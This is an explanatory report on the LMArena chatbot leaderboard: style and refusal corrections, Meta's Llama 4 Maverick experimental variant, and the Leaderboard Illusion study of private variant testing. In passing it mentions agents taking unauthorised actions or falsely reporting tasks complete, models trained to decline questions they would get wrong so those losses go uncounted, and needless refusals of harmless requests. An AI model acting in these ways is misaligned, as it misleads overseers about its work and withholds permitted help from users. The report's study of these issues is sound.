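In 2024, LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. Arena doesn't seem to have published any. Its 2025 work on tone still relied on ordinary votes, and its log lists no trial of style up to October 2026. Arena has run an experiment that turned some ordinary chats into battles, but this changed how it collects votes rather than how the answers look.

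Formatting would be the easiest feature to test. Arena could take an answer, remove the heading and bold formatting without changing the words, and show each version to a random half of users. Any difference in how often the two versions won would come from the formatting. The result could depend on the task, because headings help a reader find things in a long guide but look odd in a condolence letter.

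Length is harder to test because adding words also adds content, even if the content is filler. Researchers could write several longer versions of the same answer, such as one with worked steps, one with extra examples and one that only repeats itself. If voters liked the first two but not the third, correcting for length itself would be a mistake. If they liked all three about equally, the case for correcting would be much stronger.

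### Scale AI's version

Scale AI built style control into its SEAL Showdown leaderboard from the start. Each comparison is between the model the user has been talking to and a randomly selected opponent. Users can skip the comparison before seeing either answer. If they continue, they can choose one answer or say that both are good or both bad. The regression treats either kind of tie as half a win for each model, and adjusts for any advantage a model gets from already being part of the conversation.

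Scale AI corrects for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. It counts all formatting elements together, whereas Arena counts headings, lists and bold text separately. It also uses the raw difference in length, so 100 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. The table shows how each correction changed some models' ranks when the leaderboard launched in September 2025.

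| Model | No correction | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Length made the biggest difference for Google's models, which wrote the longest answers on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost first place, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash would have dropped from fifth to tenth if Scale AI had corrected for length alone.

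Correcting for loading time may also remove credit for better answers. Showdown's users preferred slower answers, though nobody wants to wait for its own sake. "Thinking" models are slow because they work through a problem before answering, and in Scale AI's data, the thinking versions of Claude did better than the standard ones on difficult prompts. Correcting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and part of that drop may be lost credit for better answers.

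On easier prompts, thinking made little difference, so users there may have been giving credit for the wait itself. An experiment could separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the answer more cleanly than it could for length, because Scale AI would only have to delay some finished answers by a few random seconds, leaving their content unchanged.

Correcting for formatting is better justified for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than for other models. They didn't consistently format their answers when Scale AI called them through the API, and Scale AI showed users the raw output. They may therefore have lost votes because of how they were connected rather than what they wrote. Correcting for formatting alone lifted o3 from ninth to fifth, but the other two corrections cancelled out the gain.

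Scale AI gives the same warning as LMSYS, that factors it didn't measure could explain the apparent effects of style. A "style-controlled" rank also depends on what the operator counts as style. Showdown's correction would lower the score of a slow, careful model, but Arena's would not, because it doesn't include loading time.

### Correcting for refusals

None of Arena's four style features counts refusals, but correcting for length probably restores some of the points models lose by refusing, because refusals tend to be short. Refusals also make the weight for length a little too large, because some votes that seem to favour longer answers are votes against refusals.

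In 2024, LMSYS suggested correcting for refusals more directly by adding words associated with them as another feature. Outside researchers can try this on the public votes because LMArena's released ranking code accepts extra features. But counting words would be crude, because phrases such as "I cannot" also appear in disclaimers.

Better detection would not solve the larger problem, which is that a single weight for refusals would treat needless and justified ones alike. If the regression gave points back for every refusal, a model that refused to tell harmless jokes would rank as though it had told them, even though voters had good reason to mark it down.

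Another option is to leave out every battle in which either model refuses. The ranking would then show how good the models are when they do answer, which is useful to someone whose requests never provoke refusals. But a developer could exploit this rule by training a model to decline the kinds of question it usually gets wrong, so that those losses would never count.

Arena already filters picture requests out of its text ranking, which is easier to defend than filtering out ethical refusals. No text model could have made the picture, but when one model refuses a task on ethical grounds, the other often does it.

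Weighting refusals of harmful and harmless requests differently would avoid some of these problems. The ranking could give points back for refusing to help with a crime while keeping the full penalty for refusing a request for a joke. But someone would first have to decide which requests are harmful.

### Reversing the votes

Movva and colleagues made a more drastic correction by reversing 1,000 votes against refusals, so that the model that refused counted as the winner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into one it would win about 66% of the time. Of the 30 models, 16 rose or fell by at least 50 points.

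Those shifts are too large to be realistic for Arena as a whole. Suppose a model is evenly matched with its rivals except on the 5% of prompts that it alone refuses, where it wins 14% of decided votes. Turning all its losses on those prompts into wins would raise its score by about 30 points. To gain 112 points this way, it would have to be the only model refusing in nearly a fifth of its battles. The kind of vote that was reversed was probably much more common in the recalculated sample than it is on Arena overall.

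The direction of the change is more informative, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's large gain suggests that it had lost many votes by refusing requests that other models accepted. A company comparing chatbots for use in schools might want to know that before relying on the ranking.

Style control leaves every vote as the user cast it and changes how much of the result counts towards the model, whereas reversing a vote records a preference for the refusal when the user chose the other answer. The recalculated ranking therefore shows which model would do best if voters had preferred the refusals in those battles.

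There is a case for overruling the voters. Someone who asks for instructions to hurt another person may like the answer, but the person who gets hurt has no vote. A ranking based on users' satisfaction therefore leaves out harm to everyone else, however honestly people vote. That's a good reason not to treat Arena's score as a measure of safety, but the votes may still be an accurate record of what users liked, which is all the score is meant to measure.

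Reversing votes also requires someone to decide which ones were unsafe. Reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should write the lurid fiction in Movva and colleagues' examples. A researcher with stricter views would reverse more votes than one with looser views, and would get a different ranking from the same battles.

Style control also requires judgement, because someone has to decide that headings are presentation and worked steps are substance. Arena's team recognised this when it hesitated to make style control the default. But a user who dislikes the correction can consult the uncorrected ranking, and neither version misrepresents how anyone voted. Movva and colleagues' scores are likewise easier to defend as a test of how much the ranking depends on votes for unsafe answers than as a truer version of the public's preferences.

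Another approach is to use a separate leaderboard. In October 2026 Arena launched one for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answering questions. Called the Alignment Index, it uses real sessions to measure failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely reporting a task as complete. A similar leaderboard for refusals could show how often each model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. It would still need a definition of harm, but readers could reject that definition and keep the record of what voters chose.

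## What happened with Llama 4 Maverick?

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena Score that a different, unreleased version had earned. That version ranked second on the leaderboard, while the one people could download ranked 32nd. The unreleased version wrote very differently, mostly in ways that Arena's voters tend to reward.

### Meta's announcement

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on Saturday 5 April. Both were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), says in its opening list of takeaways that Maverick offers the best performance for its cost in its class, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Meta also invites readers in that list to download Maverick that day.

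Meta didn't explain in the announcement's text how the experimental version differed from the download, or mention that the download didn't include it. The fine print described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*. The only other clue to the difference was the model's name on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

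The score put Maverick just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta could quote it on launch day because Arena counted votes cast before a model's release. Arena later explained that it announced the score of a model tested before release once the model had received 2,000 votes since testing began.

Meta's claim about the public version's performance for cost was especially doubtful because it relied on the experimental version's score. AI services usually charge by the token, and the experimental version wrote much longer answers, so it would have cost more per answer at the same price per token.

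People who downloaded the model soon noticed that it behaved differently from the version on Arena. On 7 April, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) that the behaviour differed even when users followed Meta's recommended setup instructions. He called the Arena version's character "juvenile" but thought the public version was better than its reputation, describing it as "quite smart", with a reasonable tone.

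### Arena's response

Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena said that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to update its policies and add the public version to the leaderboard. It also released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with their prompts, answers and votes. According to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, Arena acknowledged that style and tone had been "an important factor".

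*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that by 12 April the public version was ranked separately, in 32nd place. The Decoder pointed out that score differences between models were often marginal, so the drop of thirty places may reflect only a small difference in score. Two widely used Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, also ranked below some older systems at the time.

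The public version did better on tests with fixed answers. On an index that combines many such tests, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking when the model was released. The two ranks aren't directly comparable, because the lists cover different models, but they support Lambert's view that the public version was fairly capable and simply less popular with voters.

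Technical problems may also have lowered Llama 4 Maverick's Arena score. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said that the services running Llama 4 would need several days to get their set-ups right. If those problems affected the copy on Arena, some early votes would have reflected faults unrelated to the model's style.

### Inside the released battles

One of the battles that drew attention was about the video game *Fortnite*. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Llama 4 launch sparks open source debate* (2025) reports that Claude gave a short, correct answer and the experimental Llama 4 gave a long, inaccurate one with emojis, but the vote went to Llama 4.

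A commenter on blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter wrote that nearly every Maverick answer opened with a line like "That's a very insightful question!" Replies to simple questions often ran to more than 1,000 words, with jokes, unnecessary bold text and pointless numbered lists. The commenter suspected that this style helped hide mistakes, since a wrong sum is obvious at the top of a short answer but easy to miss in a long one.

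Beebom's reporter also read the battles and was baffled that users kept choosing long, often wrong answers. These reactions help describe the answers, but they don't show how often a wrong answer beat a right one. None of these readers reported a count, and people tend to share the most absurd examples. The readers also knew which answers came from the disputed model, while the voters saw two anonymous answers.

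### The two versions compared

Findeis and colleagues made a more systematic comparison. They could no longer use the experimental Arena version, so they took its answers from Arena's release and gave the same prompts to the public version. Their LLM judge then compared each pair of answers. Positive figures below mean the Arena version showed more of the trait, and negative figures mean the public version did.

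| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.03 |
| More avoidant | −0.07 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

The top figures are close to the maximum of 1. A strength of 0.97 means the judge found a difference in verbosity on at least 97% of the prompts and picked the Arena version as wordier at least 98% of the time. The Arena version was more enthusiastic almost as consistently.

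Most of the changes were likely to win votes. Findeis and colleagues found that Arena's voters in the 2024 battles favoured verbose and enthusiastic answers and disliked avoidant ones. The exception is that the Arena version followed requested formats less strictly than the public one, although voters usually reward following them. Its long, chatty style may sometimes have conflicted with what the user had asked for.

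The comparison is weaker evidence about accuracy. Factual correctness isn't among the five traits with the most negative scores, so the judge can't have rated the Arena version much less accurate than the public one. The reports of wrong answers could still be true, because both versions may have made similar mistakes and the judge was unreliable on questions of fact.

### Meta's explanations

Meta faced two accusations, and its strongest denial addressed only one. Beebom reported that someone claiming to be a former employee had alleged, on a forum popular with Chinese people in North America, that Meta's leaders had mixed test questions from various benchmarks into Llama 4's training. Al-Dahle replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". Arena's visitors write their own questions, so there is no fixed set to leak, and the denial was not relevant to the 1,417 score.

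Meta didn't deny that its Arena score came from a special version. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena". This account makes the high rank sound like a side effect of building a good conversational model.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 29 April, excerpted in Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". He said the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. He argued that benchmarks like Arena are easy to game and that Meta should pay more attention to what people value in its products.

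Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He added that Zuckerberg had been very upset and had lost confidence in everyone involved. The use of a separate model on Arena was already public, but LeCun's remark suggests that Meta had done something similar with other tests, though he doesn't name them in the quoted passages.

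### Misrepresentation or poor labelling?

Meta's critics can point out that the company used the score to advertise a model that people could download, when a different model had received it. Lambert called the results "fake", and Willison, who follows new models closely, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model behind it.

In Meta's defence, it disclosed in both the main text and the fine print that the score came from an experimental chat version. Tuning a chatbot to please people is normal. The Decoder thought it likely that other developers optimised for Arena in similar ways, and training a model on human preferences targets roughly what Arena measures. Arena's statement objected to unclear labelling but didn't condemn the tuning.

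Meta's tuning of the model is easier to defend than its announcement. Customers wanted to know how good the downloadable Maverick was, and they couldn't tell from the words "experimental chat version" that the download would write very differently. The second-place ranking impressed Willison, who later said he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. If an expert could miss this, many ordinary readers must have missed it too. Meta's disclosure makes it harder to argue that the company lied, but the announcement was still misleading.

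Arena shares some of the blame. Its policy, last updated in May 2024, allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously but limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could download or use through an API or a public service (LMSYS, 2024). The experimental version shouldn't have been on the leaderboard unless Meta was offering it through one of its own products. Arena said soon afterwards that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its listing of the experimental version.

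The Verge reported that Meta hadn't explicitly broken Arena's rules. That is true in that no rule required the tested version to match the released one. Arena's policymakers seem to have assumed that a model's name would refer to a single model.

### Arena's new rules

The policy changes that Arena promised on 8 April are hard to date exactly. A mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* requires models on the leaderboard to be "generally available to the public", which is slightly stricter than the earlier requirement that third parties could access them. It still doesn't require the tested and released versions to be identical.

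Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026 has an explicit rule for developers who want a leaderboard score for a model before its general release. They must now confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one they intend to release, and they have two weeks to release it. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

If a model was first tested anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after release. Developers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days, so they can't withdraw it as soon as they have a good score to advertise.

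These rules would probably have prevented the confusion over Maverick, because Meta would have had to release the chatty version or give up its score. But they don't stop a company from tuning a model for Arena's voters and then releasing it. The score would then apply to the product customers use, and they would get the same long, enthusiastic answers that voters saw.

### Did style win the votes?

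Arena's voters ranked a model second even though it was extremely wordy, enthusiastic and heavily formatted. They didn't know which company had made it, so Meta's reputation can't explain the result. The episode shows that two models with almost the same name can get very different results from the same kind of voter.

When Arena's ordinary style control removed the estimated effect of length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from 2nd place to 5th, so the gap between 2nd and 32nd place is not a good measure of the effect of style.

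The experimental version may not have fallen further under style control for several reasons. Style control doesn't correct for jokes or enthusiasm, and Arena reported that the model also dropped in a ranking that corrected for tone as well as length and formatting. The correction uses average weights, which may fit such an unusual model badly. The experimental version may also have given better answers, apart from their style. The public version's 32nd place was probably an uncorrected rank, so comparing it with the experimental version's corrected fifth place exaggerates the gap left unexplained by style control.

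Findeis and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on two differences that aren't purely stylistic. A strength of −0.07 for avoidance means that the public version was more avoidant on a larger share of prompts than the Arena version, by 7 percentage points. In the 2024 battles, the more avoidant answer won 17% of decided votes. At that rate, being less avoidant would put the Arena version about 16 rating points ahead of the public one. By the same method, following the requested format less strictly would lower its rating by about 14 points, nearly cancelling that lead.

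The comparison can't measure the remaining differences well, including those in knowledge and reasoning. Meta hasn't explained how it trained the experimental version. Extra training on conversations could have improved its ability to identify what people wanted as well as its tone. Zuckerberg's remark suggests that tuning for Arena produced the high rank, but that tuning may have changed the content of the answers as well as their style.

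No one voted on the pairs that Findeis and colleagues assembled. The experimental version's votes came from battles against other companies' models, and an AI judge compared it with the public version. If people voted on those pairs, the results would show directly how much more they liked the chatty version. A second vote, with the chatty answers rewritten in the public version's plainer style but keeping the same facts and reasoning, would then show how much of that preference depended on style.

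The claim that voters preferred flattery to the truth is just as uncertain. In the *Fortnite* battle, a wrong, chatty answer beat a correct, plain one. But the voter may not have known the right answer, and one vote isn't enough to tell whether the emojis, the detail or the confident tone made the difference.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before the launch. A developer with that many versions can see which one scores best without knowing why.

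## Could developers select the versions that voters like best?

Developers can select the versions that voters like best because Arena lets them test several unreleased versions of a model, see the scores in private and release whichever they choose. Part of the top version's lead is luck, which disappears as new votes come in. The rest lasts because voters prefer that version, though perhaps for the tone or length of its answers rather than for its knowledge.

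### Counting the private variants

Researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion* in April 2025. They disclose that Cohere had a stake in the result because it enters its own chatbots on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. When they asked Arena about it in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several private variants, unreleased versions that appear under aliases.

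The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles with past copies of the leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 developers. These sources didn't show private variants, apparently because Arena removes their battles before releasing data. So from January to March 2025 they ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day and asked the models who they were. Arena discards such conversations, so the script shouldn't have affected the ranking. As a further precaution, the script then asked an easy question, such as whether the Earth is round, and voted for a tie.

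After 5,864 battles, the researchers had found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. In a smaller search of Arena's leaderboard for models that read images, they found 16 more from Meta. Meta led partly because it was preparing for Llama 4 at the time of the search. Other developers may test just as heavily before their own launches.

The count of 27 is an estimate, because models can be wrong about who made them. Some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and a model another company built from Meta's downloadable Llama might well call itself Llama. Four of the 27 attributions rest on only one or two replies. But the script could also have missed variants that seldom appeared, and the researchers found 14 more whose makers they couldn't identify. Arena didn't dispute the figure in its published reply.

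Meta's variants differed in style. When the script asked one called "polus" who it was, it replied, "Llama, trained by Meta." Another, "spider", praised the "refreshingly direct question", answered it, said there would be "no fluff", and added a long paragraph about its training. This style resembles that of the experimental Maverick that later came second on Arena, but the researchers don't know which variant became that model. They also couldn't see the variants' scores, so their evidence shows only that Meta could have picked the top scorer.

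Other companies may have been doing the same. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead the next day. The researchers think it unlikely that Google did this without testing several variants at once.

### Separating luck from a real advantage

Suppose a developer submits 50 copies of the same model. They all have the same true score, but each collects its own votes, so chance raises some measured scores and lowers others. If the standard error (the typical size of these chance errors) is 5 points, the highest of the 50 scores will be about 11 points too high on average, because the largest of 50 random draws from a bell curve averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean.

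For evenly matched models, the paper's appendix gives the standard error as

standard error ≈ 347 / √(number of decided votes)

A standard error of 5 points therefore requires about 4,800 decided votes per copy.

New votes remove the error because new voters have no reason to favour the lucky copy. If Arena scored the chosen copy only on votes cast after its release, the 11-point advantage would disappear immediately, on average. If Arena pooled old and new votes, the advantage would fall to about 5.5 points once the copy had as many new votes as old ones, and to about 1 point once it had nine times as many.

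The result is very different if the 50 variants aren't copies. One may be friendlier, another write longer answers, and another refuse less often. Suppose these differences give their true scores a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers' example figure. With the same standard error of 5 points, the top scorer will appear about 46 points better than the average variant. Nearly 44 of those points are real, so collecting more votes won't remove them.

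The table shows how both effects grow with the number of variants, in points of Arena Score.

| Variants tested | Luck, if all are equally good | Lasting gain, if they differ | Luck, if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 30 | 2 |
| 27 | 10 | 39 | 2 |
| 50 | 11 | 44 | 3 |

Luck contributes less when the variants differ, because the winner is usually the one voters really prefer. The lasting gain is measured against picking a variant at random, so a developer with good tests of its own might have found part of it without Arena.

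A developer that releases whichever variant voters prefer can end up with a more compliant chatbot without intending to, or knowing why voters preferred it. Suppose two variants are identical except that one refuses 1% of requests and the other refuses 5%, and rival models would answer all the requests they refuse. Based on the win rates Pasch found for ethical refusals, the first variant's true score would be about 10 points higher. If each variant's score had a standard error of 5 points, the one that refuses less would come out ahead about nine times in ten.

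Style control would remove much of the gain from choosing a wordier variant, but little of the gain from choosing one that refuses less, jokes more or sounds more confident.

Selection can also change which company appears to be ahead. Suppose company A's variants have an average true score of 1,200 and company B's average 1,210, with the same spread of 20 points. If A tests 27 variants and B enters one at random, A's chosen model will have a true score of about 1,239, well ahead of B's. The ranking would correctly show that voters prefer A's released model, but it would be a poor guide to which company builds better models, because B could have gained just as much by testing as many variants.

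### Cohere's experiment on Arena

The researchers tried both kinds of selection in March 2025 with Aya Vision, a Cohere model that can read images. They first submitted two copies of the smaller version without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two scores were not evidence of a difference in rank because their margins of error overlapped. The margins were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising. But the result does support the researchers' point that chance alone can move a model past several rivals. A company that could publish the better of the two scores would gain four places, even if Arena's rank spreads showed that the places meant little.

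The researchers then compared two variants of the larger version. Both had been strong candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. On Arena, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap here too, but if they are 95% margins, chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time.

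Voters therefore probably did like one of the two variants more than the other. That fits a spread of around 20 points in the true scores, but one pair isn't enough to tell how much the variants of a typical model differ. The size of the lasting gain depends on this spread, which the researchers couldn't measure for Meta or Google.

### The 100-point claim

The best-known number from the study's first version was much larger. The Decoder reported in 2025 that, according to the researchers, entering ten variants could raise a score by around 100 points.

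Arena objected that this number came from a simulation unrelated to its votes. The researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and recorded the highest. The result depended on the width they chose for the curve, which Arena called arbitrary. In Arena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The objection to the 100-point figure is sound. For the best of ten variants to score 100 points above their average, the measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the study gives no evidence that variants of one model differ that much. But Arena's 11-point figure comes from simulating identical variants, so it measures only the gain from luck, not the gain from choosing among variants that voters like to different degrees.

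Arena said in *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the simulation, that the researchers had mixed up chance errors with real differences between variants. It argued that the real differences were "not a problem" because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!"

The researchers accepted part of this criticism. In the revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they simulate battles and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them, and the gain falls to about 50 points for 20 variants. They also add a calculation for identical variants, which gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and they agree that this gain disappears as votes accumulate. Their formula uses an approximation that overestimates the gain. The exact multiplier of 2.25 would give about 14 points, close to Arena's 11.

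They rejected the claim that the whole gain disappears. In their formula, when the variants truly differ, some gain remains however many votes the winner receives. The revision is inconsistent, because a box summarising the findings still gives the gain from ten variants as about 100 points.

The remaining dispute is whether the lasting gain is a distortion. Arena says that any sizeable boost must come from "substantial model improvements". In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people, that is "a positive thing". Developers need to learn what users want, and a version that voters prefer may well suit customers better too.

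But a version can win more votes without being better in any other way. Cohere's two candidates were about equally good on its internal tests, yet their Arena scores differed by 38 points. If the preferred variant was simply chattier, calling the difference a substantial improvement would be an exaggeration. Selecting the version that Arena's voters like helps customers only to the extent that they want the same things as those voters.

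Arena first responded publicly that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so nobody can simply report their highest test score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because it ignored the possibility that a developer could test dozens of models and release the winner. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model showing how many variants the developer had tested and how the others had scored. Readers could then tell whether a company had one lucky or unusually popular variant or several strong ones.

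The study later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the conference abstract, Singh, Nan and colleagues no longer name Meta, Google or OpenAI, and write that "one provider" tested 27 variants before releasing a model that ranked second. They also specify that a claimed 112% gain from training on Arena data was measured on ArenaHard, a separate test. Arena had complained that this test uses an AI judge rather than human voters. In their conference slides, the researchers still presented private testing as a way to raise scores and criticized how Arena distributed battles and retired models.

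### Did every developer have the same chance?

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's systems could handle, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI.

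The researchers didn't accept this, and their revised version still refers to an "unstated policy" and "preferred providers". They had found no private variants from academic labs, and Cohere had submitted none before it began studying the practice. Cohere's nine tests show that Arena would help a smaller company that asked. But Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording hadn't made this clear and that some developers may not have known they could.

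Arena also showed some models far more often than others. For each company, the researchers found the model that had appeared in the largest share of a single day's battles. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles they sampled on 28 February 2025, and a private Google variant called "enigma" appeared in 52 of 152 on 31 January. The highest share for Reka, a small start-up, was 5 of 151. These are peaks from small samples, so they exaggerate the usual differences between companies.

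Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That explanation is reasonable for GPT-4.5, which had just come out, but less so for an unreleased variant that no user could choose. Extra battles make a model's score more precise but don't in themselves raise it. The added precision lets a company compare its variants more reliably, and the extra battles also give it more data.

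A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could ask for only 20% of their models' battle data. The researchers estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Private variants add to a company's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

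A large collection of old prompts gives a company some idea of what voters will ask next, because people often ask the same things. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% were sent to them again, word for word, in January. However, the shares are estimates of how much data companies could have collected, and don't show what any of them did with it.

Arena also said that the researchers had put open models' share at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The 8.8% covers only 41 models with permissive licences, which the researchers call "open-source". They call another 83, including Llama and Google's Gemma, "open-weight", because people can download them but under more restrictive licences. Those 83 received 29.7% of the data, which brings the total for both groups to 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

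The 8.8% figure is therefore misleading on its own, but the wider complaint doesn't depend on it. Open models of both kinds made up about half of the 243 models but received less than 40% of the data.

### Retired models

The researchers say that Arena "silently deprecated" 205 of the 243 models by almost never showing them. They counted a model as silently deprecated if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired. The two groups must overlap, because 205 and 47 add up to more than 243. If all 47 listed models were also among the 205, Arena would have retired 158 without announcing it.

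About 88% of the open-weight models, 89% of the open-source models and 80% of the proprietary ones were retired. That difference is much smaller than the difference in data, and old models of every kind eventually drop out.

Removing a model can still make its score misleading if voters' requests change afterwards. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to a little over half by January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian but was removed early would have missed many of the battles that suited it. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the whole ranking. However, the researchers made the models' strengths differ sharply between the tasks, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and only 20% on the second. The simulation therefore shows that the problem is possible but doesn't measure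 how large it is on Arena.

LMArena accepted the criticism about transparency and promised to mark retired models clearly. It began listing them publicly on 15 June 2025.

### What the rules allow now

Arena still lets developers test multiple variants before a release, and its policy now says so. The number of variants has no fixed limit but is "subject to our system's constraints". Once a variant has enough votes for a stable score, Arena gives the developer the results privately and removes the variant from the site. The developer can also withdraw a variant earlier. If a model is already public, Arena won't stop a test once it has started, and it publishes the score.

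Under the site's policy, private variants could appear in up to 80% of battles. Every battle must include at least one public model, but only 20% of battles have to be between two public models.

Arena uses a "preliminary" label to warn readers that a previously tested model's score may still be partly due to luck. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to keep a similar label until a model had 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule is stricter because it covers every model that was first tested anonymously, but it doesn't specify how many votes a model needs to lose the label or whether the earlier votes are removed from the score. If the earlier votes still count, 2,000 new votes would only reduce an 11-point error from 3,000 test votes to about 7 points.

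No rule addresses the lasting gain, which is consistent with Arena's view that it isn't a problem. The researchers had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a company could test, for example to three at a time, but Arena adopted neither proposal. By the estimates in the table above, a limit of three would cut the lasting gain from 39 points to 16 for a company that would otherwise test 27. But if the limit applied only to variants tested at the same time, a company could get round it by running several rounds.

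Arena says that public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments for accuracy and users' experience. In its policy of 30 April 2026, those adjustments included showing new and leading models more often. The later text drops that example but still allows the practice. Arena reweights the votes when it calculates scores, so a model shouldn't gain or lose points just because it appears more often.

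In mid-2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. Under its current policy, it promises to publish only "a fraction" of the data. The earlier policy also limited developers to samples of up to 20% of the votes from a private test. Under the current one, Arena shares conversation data with developers, with no stated limit.

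The leaderboard currently shows which models Arena has retired and which scores are preliminary. The policy doesn't require Arena or the developer to disclose how many variants came before a model, or how they scored.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena has a commercial reason to allow generous private testing, because it sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. According to its FAQ, these evaluations help customers "shape and improve their future products". Revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026, according to Constantin, and it depends on usage rather than fixed subscriptions, so Arena earns more when customers run more evaluations.

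Arena could lose sales if it strictly limited the number of variants or published the results of every failed one. A company might not pay to test an early model if a poor result would become public. But keeping these results private makes it harder for everyone else to judge how a leading model got its score.

This doesn't mean that companies can buy a higher rank. None of the evidence in the dispute shows Arena changing a score for a customer, and a ranking known to be for sale would soon be of little use to anyone. The paid service also can't explain what the researchers found, because Arena launched it in September 2025, five months after their data ended.

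The more realistic concern is that Arena writes the rules on testing and disclosure while earning money from companies that benefit from lenient rules. The analyses it sells could also help customers choose what to test next. Arena doesn't say in its policy whether buying evaluations affects how many private variants a company can enter. Since it allots places for these variants according to its capacity, it could settle the question by stating that payment plays no part, and let outsiders check by publishing how many variants each company tests.

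## What does a model learn when it is trained on such votes?

A model trained on Arena's votes learns to produce whatever tends to win them, and training can turn a mild preference among voters into a strong tendency in the model. In two experiments, training on these votes made models do much worse on safety tests. In one of the experiments, reversing 1,000 of the votes undid much of the damage, which suggests that developers can use this kind of data without accepting all of its effects.

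### From votes to behaviour

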